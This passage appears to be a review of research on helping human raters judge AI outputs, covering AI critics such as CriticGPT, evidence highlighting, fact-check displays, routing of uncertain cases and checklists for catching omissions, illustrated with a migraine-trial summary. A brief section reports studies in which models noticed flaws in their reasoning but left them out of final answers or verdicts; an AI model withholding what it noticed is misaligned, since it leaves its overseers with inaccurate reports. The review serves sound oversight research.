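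For the model-written summaries, we can't tell how much of the rise from 54% to 78% came from raters finding real flaws, because the study had no flawless copies for comparison and some of those summaries may have been fine. The critic was also trained on data from the same pool of raters it later helped, so its criteria for a flaw were probably close to theirs.

The benefit was also harder to find in comparisons, the format RLHF mostly uses. Saunders and colleagues first tried giving critiques to raters who were choosing between summaries, and measured accuracy against the pooled judgment of five unaided raters. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the model's critiques produced small gains that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the experiment.

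All of this concerns a 2022 model, whose critiques people rated as substantially less helpful than human-written ones. Current models are far stronger.

### Critiques about missing content

Raters sorted each flaw into one of four categories: coverage (the summary lacks relevant information from the passage), accuracy, coherence, and other. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, and raters' lists of flaws grew most in that category. The number of accuracy flaws they listed rose only modestly. The focus on coverage makes the study more relevant to omissions than almost any other published work on critiques.

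Raters also graded each flaw's severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. The number of minor flaws they found rose the most with help, although the numbers of major and critical flaws rose too. The paper reports category and severity separately, so it does not show how many of the additional coverage flaws were minor. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws raters found with help were unimportant or nit-picky.

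Coverage critiques may be common whether or not they are useful, because a model can write "the summary should mention X" about almost any sentence in the source. In one of the paper's examples, the source is a story about a world with an eighth day of the week. In four of its six critiques, the model suggested, in slightly different words, that the answer mention the story's "Transitioners". A person marked one of these critiques helpful and the other three unhelpful. Perhaps the repetition was the problem, but it is also hard to tell whether a reader needs to know about the Transitioners.

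The 27% and 45% figures don't show whether critiques help with omissions, because they combine the inaccuracies and missing details that writers planted in the misleading summaries. Saunders and colleagues published the data, including the intended flaws, so anyone could sort the flaws by kind and calculate a detection rate for each.

### The 2024 test on code

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of flawed code. In one, raters had inserted the bugs. In the other, ChatGPT had made the bugs itself, and a rater had caught them during ordinary work. These natural bugs were less severe and easier to find, since a rater had already found them.

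The raters had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. Other raters, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The gap between these figures is a reason to also test a critic on kinds of flaws it wasn't trained on. Preferences are also weaker evidence than detections, because raters may like a critique for its style.

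CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. In one published example, it reviewed a short encryption program, and at least one of its confident warnings was false. Invented bugs and trivial complaints were much more common in critiques by models than in those by people.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false claims. To control this trade-off, the team had CriticGPT write 28 candidate critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

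reward-model score + bonus × number of passages commented on.

A larger bonus favours longer, more thorough critiques, but these contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the bonus without retraining the critic, but they did not know which size would produce the best ratings.

They also tested raters and the critic together, by putting CriticGPT's critique in the rater's answer box for her to edit. Raters often deleted the critic's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than raters alone, and other raters preferred the teams' critiques 60% of the time. Compared with the critic alone, the teams were no more thorough but made fewer false claims. So the raters helped mostly by deleting bad comments, which does little about flaws the critic missed.

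In a further experiment, raters had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques did not significantly help. Producing a correct solution to such problems had taken many attempts, and the critic, which had only one attempt, could not find the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

### Why bugs say little about missing caveats

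CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quotation from the code. This works well for bugs, which are usually in a particular line, but a missing caveat has no line to quote, so the format makes a critic more likely to comment on what is present than on what is missing. A critic can get around this by quoting a nearby sentence. CriticGPT sometimes did something similar, as when it quoted a line of an encryption program and warned that the program never checked whether a message had been altered.

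Bugs are also easier to agree on because programmers can often run the code and see the same failure. Whether a missing caveat matters depends on the reader, so a rater can confirm that it is missing and still not know whether to accept the critique.

In the same study, McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated answers that had been called flawless, without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The two groups of answers differed, because one contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. The people who saw critiques might also have accepted some wrong ones, and McAleese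 and colleagues don't say how many of the problems were omissions. Still, the result suggests that AI critics can find flaws that raters missed in ordinary answers.

### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not explain

A model may be able to classify an answer as flawed without being able to tell a rater what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two summaries and comparing two ways to choose between them. In one, the model's classifier picked the summary less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person picked the summary with the less serious valid critique. If the classifier's picks are better, it is using information that is missing from the critiques.

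For summaries, the classifier's picks were better than those based on critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. On two of four artificial tasks, including adding long numbers, the critiques did better. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the classifier might predict flaws from a careless author's writing style without having located any, so a gap doesn't prove that the model could explain flaws that its critiques leave out.

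McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Among the tenth of examples where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such a classifier is a poor measure of what a model could report.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes part of the gap visible. *MMPCBench* (2026) gave five models flawed inputs, and their final answers omitted 46% of the flaws they had identified in their reasoning. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tested seven models on requests for recommendations, the figure was 27%. Even the reasoning can omit corrections. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models can recover from a mistake inserted into their reasoning and reach the right answer without mentioning the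 mistake.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, show that a model's verdict can mislead someone who reads nothing else. They gave models physically impossible mechanics problems and asked them to finish with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. Eleven of those 12 replies stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and still ended with "solved". Yang and Wang later let four models answer "flawed" and asked for the defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

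None of these models was asked to criticize someone else's output, so a critic might report more of what it finds. The results are a good reason to ask a critic to list everything it noticed instead of giving an overall verdict, and to test whether the new instructions cause false alarms on clean copies.

### Later studies with people

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 test with a current model and counted omissions separately. The later human studies are smaller or measure something else, and their results are mixed.

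Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. The graduates saw two answers from an AI model, and at the next stage also saw two AI critiques of those answers. In the three comparisons below, the critiques raised the number of correct answers by one to five out of 64. Adding critiques of the critiques then lowered it by one to three.

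| Questions and AI model | AI answers only | Plus critiques | Plus critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 59% | 67% | 64% |

With so few questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that more structured AI assistance had no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

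In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs with planted problems, doing some reviews from scratch and starting others from a review by ChatGPT. Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it had commented on. ChatGPT's reviews helped them find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. Even a review that named every planted problem saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment. Their focus on the code ChatGPT had commented on is worrying for omissions, because raters who look only where critiques point will not look for what is missing.

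Newer models write better critiques. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92% of the time, and those of three AI models from late 2025 were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But the models' correct criticisms raised more significant issues. The study does not show whether reading these criticisms would have helped someone judge the papers better.

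Showing raters the same critique may also make their ratings more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who saw the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are weak evidence, but a company that measures quality by agreement between raters should be careful, because raters who have read the same critique may agree only because they all followed it.

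### Using critiques in a rating procedure

Before raters see any critiques, the critic should take the same test as the raters, with planted errors, planted omissions and clean copies. AI judges without extra help often miss omissions, so a good score on errors is weak evidence that the critic can find omissions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides solutions with flaws marked by experts, which can serve as a first check on reasoning errors. The critic also needs the whole source, because a critic that sees only the migraine summary cannot point out that 48 patients stopped taking the drug. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's later code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the entire codebase and run programs.

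The best evidence on how many critiques to show is an early trial by Saunders and colleagues. Raters listed 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in each case and may have been slightly faster with four. Eight is therefore a reasonable upper limit to start from, provided the critiques describe different flaws. In one of the paper's examples, all five critiques of a summary were about the misspelling of "principles". Removing exact duplicates does not solve this, so the procedure should group critiques by flaw and show one from each group. It could also reserve some places for critiques about missing content, so that complaints about wording don't crowd them out.

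Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a critique is worth showing at all. Its expected value is

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct critique is worth ten minutes of a rater's time, checking any critique takes three, and a false alarm wastes another five. Then a critique is worth showing if it is more than 53% likely to be correct. If it quotes the trial report's line about the 48 patients, checking might take only one minute, and the threshold would fall to 40%. Helpfulness scores can be used to estimate this likelihood, but only after someone has measured what share of critiques with a given score are correct, using critiques already known to be right or wrong.

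Trębacz and colleagues let their tool miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. They report that developers change their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. Paid raters can't switch such a tool off, so they could tolerate more false alarms, although they may start dismissing them without reading them.

It is less clear whether raters should judge the output before they see the critiques. Judging first protects against the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues observed and makes over-reliance measurable, but it takes longer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at one company mostly preferred to see the AI's review first, but their preference doesn't show which order is more accurate. A planned trial with 50 students, described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized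 artificial intelligence* (2026), will lock each student's own review before showing AI feedback to some of them. The researchers will count major problems found and harmful changes of mind. Until then, a company could ask raters for a first judgment on a random fraction of outputs and compare the results with the rest.

Rejecting a critique should take no more effort than accepting one. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI suggestions reported fewer errors when they had to correct each one. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors. If "use" is a single click and "reject" requires an explanation, raters will probably accept too much. Raters' confidence doesn't reveal this problem. The 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) largely adopted an AI's suggested labels and felt more confident, but didn't work any faster. Models also appeared more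 accurate when scored against those labels. A developer that uses its own model as the critic could inflate the scores of its own outputs in the same way.

The company can plant invalid critiques to find out whether raters accept them. On a clean copy of the migraine summary, one critique might say "The summary should mention that patients over 65 got no benefit", although the last sentence already does. A rater who accepts this critique has not checked it against the summary. In other summaries, the company should plant an omission that none of the critiques mention. If raters who see critiques find fewer of these omissions than raters who don't, the critiques are drawing their attention away from the rest of the output.

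## Giving raters highlighted passages and retrieved evidence

A rater who reads a critique still has to check it against the source. Other aids take her to the evidence directly. Designers commonly use four, often in combination, and the migraine trial shows how they differ:

- Marking suspect text in the output: the word "halved" turns red in "The drug halved the number of attacks."
- Linking claims to the source: a click on "30% fewer attacks" opens the line of the trial report that gives the averages of 10 and 7.
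- Retrieving outside evidence: for a rater without the report, a search engine finds web pages about the drug, and the interface shows quotations from them.
- Adding the AI's reasoning or verdict: a note explains that 7 is 30% less than 10, or simply reads "Accurate".

Raters who see a quotation rather than a verdict still have to make the judgment themselves. In most experiments that compare the two, raters who see a verdict accept more of the AI's mistakes.

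### Marking suspect sentences in the output

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested marking with 12 people in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Each person worked through 80 AI-written answers about invented company documents. Most answers contained a planted statement that contradicted the documents, one that the documents did not support, or both. Participants had five minutes per answer to solve three multiple-choice questions and could open the documents to check.

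Without marking, participants answered 78.1% of the questions correctly. With suspect sentences highlighted in one colour, they got 84.4% right. Using separate colours for contradicted and unsupported statements raised this to 87.5%, and with written explanations added, the score was 86.9%. Only the increase from no marking to one colour was clearly larger than chance would produce. But participants ranked displays with more information as more useful, so a company that asks its raters which display they prefer may not choose the one that helps most.

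The detector behind the highlights was unusually good, flagging all 104 flawed sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. The detector was GPT-5, which had also generated the texts. When Kamei and colleagues swapped the labels in a small follow-up, people were less accurate.

Marking passages may also discourage people from checking the rest of the output. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. One common kind of detector generates several answers to the same question and marks the claims that vary, so a false claim that the model repeats every time stays unmarked. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one of the finer-grained displays of uncertainty clicked source links less often than the baseline group.

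None of the flaws planted in the experiment by Kamei and colleagues was an omission. A sentence that leaves something out, such as "Patients had 30% fewer attacks on the drug", would appear without any marking, and a rater used to seeing bad sentences marked in red might take the lack of marking as a good sign.

### Highlighting the facts behind an answer

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat the question with its key facts highlighted, then highlight the places in their answers that used those facts. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

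Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62 and recognized 84% of the correct answers instead of 79%. But they also approved 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. Given how much the students varied, the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is probably real, while the gain on correct ones could be chance.

Highlights made students more trusting, but this explains only part of the loss. By the formula for d′ given earlier, students without highlights would still have caught about 65% of the wrong answers if they had been as trusting as those with them. With highlights, d′ also fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The highlights show that the answer uses facts from the question, and a student in a hurry can mistake this for a sign that it uses them correctly.

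Nguyen and colleagues point out that highlights could still raise overall accuracy because models are usually right. By their figures, this happens once about 75% of the answers are correct. If 90 of 100 answers were correct, people with highlights would wrongly reject about 14 answers instead of 19, and wrongly accept between four and five instead of about three. That may suit someone who uses the answers, but a rater whose job is to find flaws would miss more of them.

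### Reading passages or reading an explanation

When the source is long or the rater has none, a tool can either find relevant passages for her to read or have an AI read them and explain what they show. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared these options with 80 people recruited online, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection whose authors had tried to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw an explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same ten paragraphs, and a fourth saw both. (The fifth saw arguments for both answers.)

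People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. If the study had ended there, explanations would be the obvious choice. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, and the results look very different when those claims are counted separately:

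| People's accuracy | Claim only | Passages | AI explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| When the AI's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% |

When the AI was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read, which is over-reliance as defined earlier. Reading the passages along with the explanation took longer than reading the passages alone and did not reliably prevent over-reliance.

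In 41% of the cases where people rejected a wrong explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself, for example by quoting evidence for a claim and then calling the claim false. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are probably less obvious, so raters may have fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

For about a fifth of the claims, the search also missed some of the evidence needed to judge them, and people were less accurate on those claims. One participant had to judge the claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant saw only a couple of tours mentioned in the passages but accepted the claim, which was false. A rater can't tell from such passages whether the other tours never happened or the search failed to find them.

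Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) added the full document to the comparison. They had an AI extract five items from each of three articles about threatened animals, such as the study location, the main finding and the recommended actions. They replaced 30% of the items with plausible wrong versions and asked 162 people to mark each one correct or incorrect. A third could open the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the item, and a third saw an AI explanation.

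| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Items accepted (about 70% were correct) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate, calculated from the rows above | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate, calculated from the rows above | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but the differences in detection rates were not. People with explanations missed more than half of the errors, but their overall accuracy stayed respectable because they almost never rejected a correct item. By these rates, d′, which measures how well people tell correct items from wrong ones, is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. So the explanations barely changed this ability and mostly made people more willing to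 accept items.

This was a hard test for explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each item and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that AI to justify the item even if it was wrong. The AI sometimes objected anyway. An AI that tried to find errors would mislead people less often.

Short passages worked well for simple facts, such as where the study took place. People with the full article were the most accurate on items that combined information from several parts of it, though their lead over people with passages could be due to chance. People with passages also rejected more of these items, perhaps because they couldn't find full confirmation in three paragraphs. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people extracting information from excerpts worked faster than people with full texts but missed more key information.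 Raters who use excerpts to check for omissions may have the same problem.

### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

Explanations combine evidence, reasoning about it, and a conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated these in an experiment at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as correct. Other raters, recruited online for the experiment, judged the same sentences and could search the web themselves.

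The team trained an AI fact-checker to work in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Copy the most relevant quotations word for word.
4. Explain what the quotations show about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one among the runs with a valid format, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. Its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and it was right on only 60.5% of those.

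Jain and colleagues then assigned raters to ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw arguments for both verdicts. The table shows accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of the groups:

| | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
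| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(A chart caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical results give 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

Search results with quotations were the only display that clearly improved raters' accuracy overall. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, possibly because the quotations were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but lowered raters' accuracy from 61.5% to below 50% when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no difference to accuracy.

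A verdict alone did not significantly increase over-reliance, but a verdict with a confidence score, such as "low (65%)", did. Raters who saw the score over-relied on the fact-check despite several warnings that it could be misleading. When Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' pay for reaching 80% accuracy, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts relied on wrong verdicts as much as before.

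Raters took longer per sentence with every aid than without one, and longest with search results alone. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations saved time compared with reading ten paragraphs, but raters who would otherwise do their own quick search may not save any time.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

On the full set of sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the rest. The accuracy of this combination is

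(share decided by the AI × its accuracy there) + (share decided by people × their accuracy there).

The AI decided 1,638 sentences, or 85.4%, and was right on about 92.4% of them. Unaided raters decided the other 14.6% and were right on 71.3%, so the combination was right on

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%.

In a later round, raters saw search results and quotations, and their majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Compared with the AI, unaided raters got about 30 more of the 280 right, and raters with evidence got about 67 more.

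Evidence may not account for all of the gain in the last step, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and some had more practice. In a later round, practised raters without any aid brought the combination to 90.3%, and those with evidence brought it to 90.5%. Jain and colleagues also picked the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which makes routing look slightly better than it would on new sentences. A company that copies the method should set the threshold on one set of outputs and measure accuracy on another.

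Routing also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. There is no reason to expect this for omissions and selective evidence. An AI fact-checker with access to the trial report would correctly give high confidence to the claim that patients had 30% fewer attacks. The system would therefore never send that sentence to a person, who might have asked about side effects.

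The study could not have detected such a problem, because raters judged one sentence at a time. Jain and colleagues chose single sentences because reliable labels for whole responses were harder to collect. In their example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," is accurate. If the answer failed to mention that some algal blooms are poisonous to swimmers and dogs, every sentence could still pass. So the gains from evidence and routing apply to explicit errors, and a procedure that uses these methods needs a separate check on the whole response.

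### Practised raters gained nothing

Unaided raters' average accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. On the 280 difficult sentences, it rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly better than the less practised raters had managed with quotations.

At this point, search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Raters who saw the whole fact-check, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, were right on 70.0% of the difficult sentences, significantly less often than raters who had no assistance (74.1%). The same fact-check without confidence scores had no clear effect.

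Perhaps experienced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotations told them little new, while a wrong verdict could still make them abandon a correct judgment. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the last round may also have attracted better raters. Even so, a company whose raters have months of experience should not rely on a test with beginners. It should keep a random share of its experienced raters unaided and check now and then whether those with assistance still do better.

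### Why one experiment found no added over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for explanations. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

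When the verdict was wrong, people used it 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% with neither. These differences could be due to chance. Sixty-four percent of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

All three groups saw a verdict and a certainty score, the combination that already increased over-reliance in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the other experiments. The result shows that explanations added little to the influence of a verdict and a score, but not what people would have done with the evidence alone. People could also easily be cautious by choosing "do more research", which did not commit them to an answer. A rater who has to approve or reject an output lacks that option unless the company provides it.

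Explanations made people check the evidence less. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The extra reading made no visible difference to how often people used wrong verdicts on these eight claims. It would matter more for omissions, which a rater might find only by opening the source.

### How supporting passages can hide selective evidence

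Highlighting the passages that support a summary's claims can lead a rater to miss what the summary omits. For example, a summary might say, "Among patients aged 65 and under, attacks fell by 40%." A tool that links claims to the source would highlight the figures for these patients, who went from 10 attacks a month to 6. The rater sees that the numbers match and approves the summary. If she had looked for the figures herself, she might also have read the line about patients over 65, which the summary leaves out.

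Searching for passages with similar wording has the same weakness. Irons and colleagues used the item under review as the search query, which is a sensible way to find its source. A search for "30% fewer attacks" would favour sentences about attacks. The sentence about the 48 patients who stopped taking the drug would probably rank low because it shares almost no words with the query.

*eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing with people whether it helps to show contrary passages as well. Thirty people looked for contradictions between AI answers and source documents. They identified 27.9% of the contradictions with the documents alone, 23.4% with supporting sentences highlighted, and 51.9% with both supporting and contradicting sentences highlighted. Chu and colleagues suggest that people who see support for a statement assume they have seen all the relevant evidence.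 But the drop from 27.9% to 23.4% is small for a study of 30 people, so it is safer to conclude only that supporting highlights alone did not help.

The experiment shows the effect of contrary passages once somebody has found them. The highlights came from human annotators, who had already sorted the sentences, and the documents on screen contained the contrary text. An automatic search would miss some passages and highlight others by mistake. People had also written nearly all the contradictions in the collection on purpose; only 94 of the 3,340 contradicting sentence pairs occurred naturally.

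Selective evidence poses a further difficulty, because nothing in the trial report contradicts the 40% sentence. "Patients over 65 got no benefit" is perfectly compatible with it, so a tool that looks for contradictions would label that line irrelevant. What the line contradicts is the conclusion a reader is likely to draw, that the drug works for migraine patients in general. A search for contrary passages therefore has to start from that conclusion:

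1. Write down what a reader would conclude from the output, such as "The drug works for people with migraine."
2. Search the source for anything that limits or contradicts this conclusion.
3. Show the rater those passages next to the ones that support the output's wording.

The same steps would help with the 30% sentence. A reader might conclude that the drug is worth taking, and a search for reasons against taking it would turn up the 48 patients who stopped. But a person or model has to guess the reader's conclusion correctly, and a patient and a statistician may draw different conclusions.

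No published experiment appears to have tested such a search with human raters, so its benefit for omissions and selective evidence is unknown. Its cost in false alarms is unknown too. Almost every trial report contains something that limits its main finding, and a tool told to find limitations will find some for a fair summary as well as a misleading one. A rater who sees a contrary passage beside every output may start rejecting summaries for leaving out things no reader needs. (A tool can also work in the opposite direction and flag source sentences that the summary leaves out, which the next section covers.)

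### Using evidence in a rating procedure

For explicit errors, the experiments support giving raters quotations without the AI's conclusion, at least while the raters are new to the work. To keep the rater's judgment independent, a company that also wants the AI's conclusion can record it separately and compare the two afterwards. If they disagree, the company can send the output to a second rater.

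The evidence should be on the same page as the output. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked links to outside sources, far fewer than opened the documents in their own experiment. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people also engaged more with sources when the evidence was built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button. The paper describes another study in which checking the sources helped people decide when to rely on an AI's answer but did not eliminate over-reliance.

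Jain and colleagues had a program confirm that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, a check that is easy enough for others to copy. It catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. "Attacks fell from 10 to 6" would pass even if, according to the next line of the report, older patients got no benefit. Showing a few lines on either side of the quotation helps when the missing fact is nearby. Otherwise, the rater needs the whole document and enough time to read it. For summaries that draw on many parts of a source, the company should provide the document from the start and use highlights only as a starting point for reading it.

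If the company routes uncertain cases to people, it should also send them a random sample of the cases the AI was confident about. Raters should see the source, judge each response as a whole, and report anything missing. Without this sample, nobody will know how many accurate but misleading outputs the AI is passing.

Before adopting an evidence display, the company can test it with the clean copy and the three flawed versions of the migraine summary described earlier. One group of raters would get the plain trial report, a second would get it with supporting passages highlighted, and a third would get it with both supporting and contrary passages highlighted. If the second group approves the summary about younger patients more often than the first, the highlights are making the selective evidence harder to notice. If the third group rejects that summary but also rejects many clean copies,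 d′ will show whether the contrary passages helped raters tell flawed summaries from clean ones or only made them more suspicious.

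## Listing what an output should contain and checking each item

In an item-by-item check, a rater answers a yes-or-no question about each fact the output should contain, such as "Does the summary include the share of patients who stopped taking the drug?" This is much easier than answering "Is anything missing from this summary?" because the rater knows what to look for.

Whoever writes the list still has to think of side effects. But they can work from the trial report alone, as a researcher does before planting flaws, and the same list can be used to check every summary of the trial.

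### Checking a summary of the migraine trial

A full check has five steps:

1. Extract the facts. A person or a model reads the trial report, without seeing the summary, and writes down each fact as a single statement with the line that supports it.
2. Grade each fact by how much it matters to the intended reader.
3. Look for each fact in the summary and mark it present or absent.
4. Confirm the absences by searching the whole summary again, since "one in eight gave up on the drug" is the 12% in other words.
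5. Show the rater the missing facts, the most important first, each with its line from the report.

For the summary "Patients had 30% fewer attacks on the drug" and a patient deciding whether to take it, the result might be:

| Fact from the trial report | Importance | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks fell from 10 a month to 7 | Critical | Yes |
| 12% of patients stopped because of side effects | Critical | No |
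| Patients over 65 got no benefit | Critical | No |
| 400 patients took part | Supporting | No |
| The colour of the tablets | Peripheral | No |

The rater would see the two missing critical facts and decide whether a one-sentence summary has room for them.

The same list also helps raters detect selective evidence. The sentence "Among patients aged 65 and under, attacks fell by 40%" omits both the overall result and the result for older patients. The list comes from the whole report, so unlike a search for supporting or contradicting passages, it doesn't depend on the sentence's wording.

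The items have to be specific. A summary with the words "side effects were mild" would pass the item "mentions side effects", even though one patient in eight stopped taking the drug. The check also doesn't catch invented claims. A summary could contain every fact on the list and add that patients slept better, which nobody measured, so explicit errors need a separate check.

### AI judges with an open question

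The most detailed evidence for item-by-item checks comes from AI judges. Fox and colleagues tested these judges on the clinical notes described earlier, which contain planted flaws. They work at Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two checks they recommend. They published the notes, prompts and judgements, so others can rerun the comparison.

Each judge read the transcript of a consultation and a note about the consultation. The prompt covered either unsupported statements alone or missing information as well. The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10, and did so once or eight times. Combining these options gave eight designs.

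Fox and colleagues first measured paired discrimination, the probability that a judge scores a flawed note below its clean copy, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs got 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

In ordinary use there is no clean copy to compare with, and the results without one were no better. The two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict covering missing information flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

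Rewording the prompt helped a little. Composo's own judge had been told that omissions are not errors, and deleting that instruction did not improve detection. Telling the judge to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13% to only 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. Fox and colleagues also had a program rewrite prompts and keep the versions that scored best, but the gains disappeared on new notes.

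Some of this weakness depends on the model and its settings. The judges had to answer without reasoning first. When one was allowed to reason, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. With an ordinary prompt, a judge from another model family flagged 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the clean ones. A company should therefore test the judge it plans to use, though both of these judges were still far better at detecting errors than omissions.

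### AI judges with a list

Fox and colleagues then tried two checks that work from a list. The multi-step check uses separate AI calls:

- One call extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
- Another drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
- Further calls look for each fact in the note, then look again for those that seem absent.

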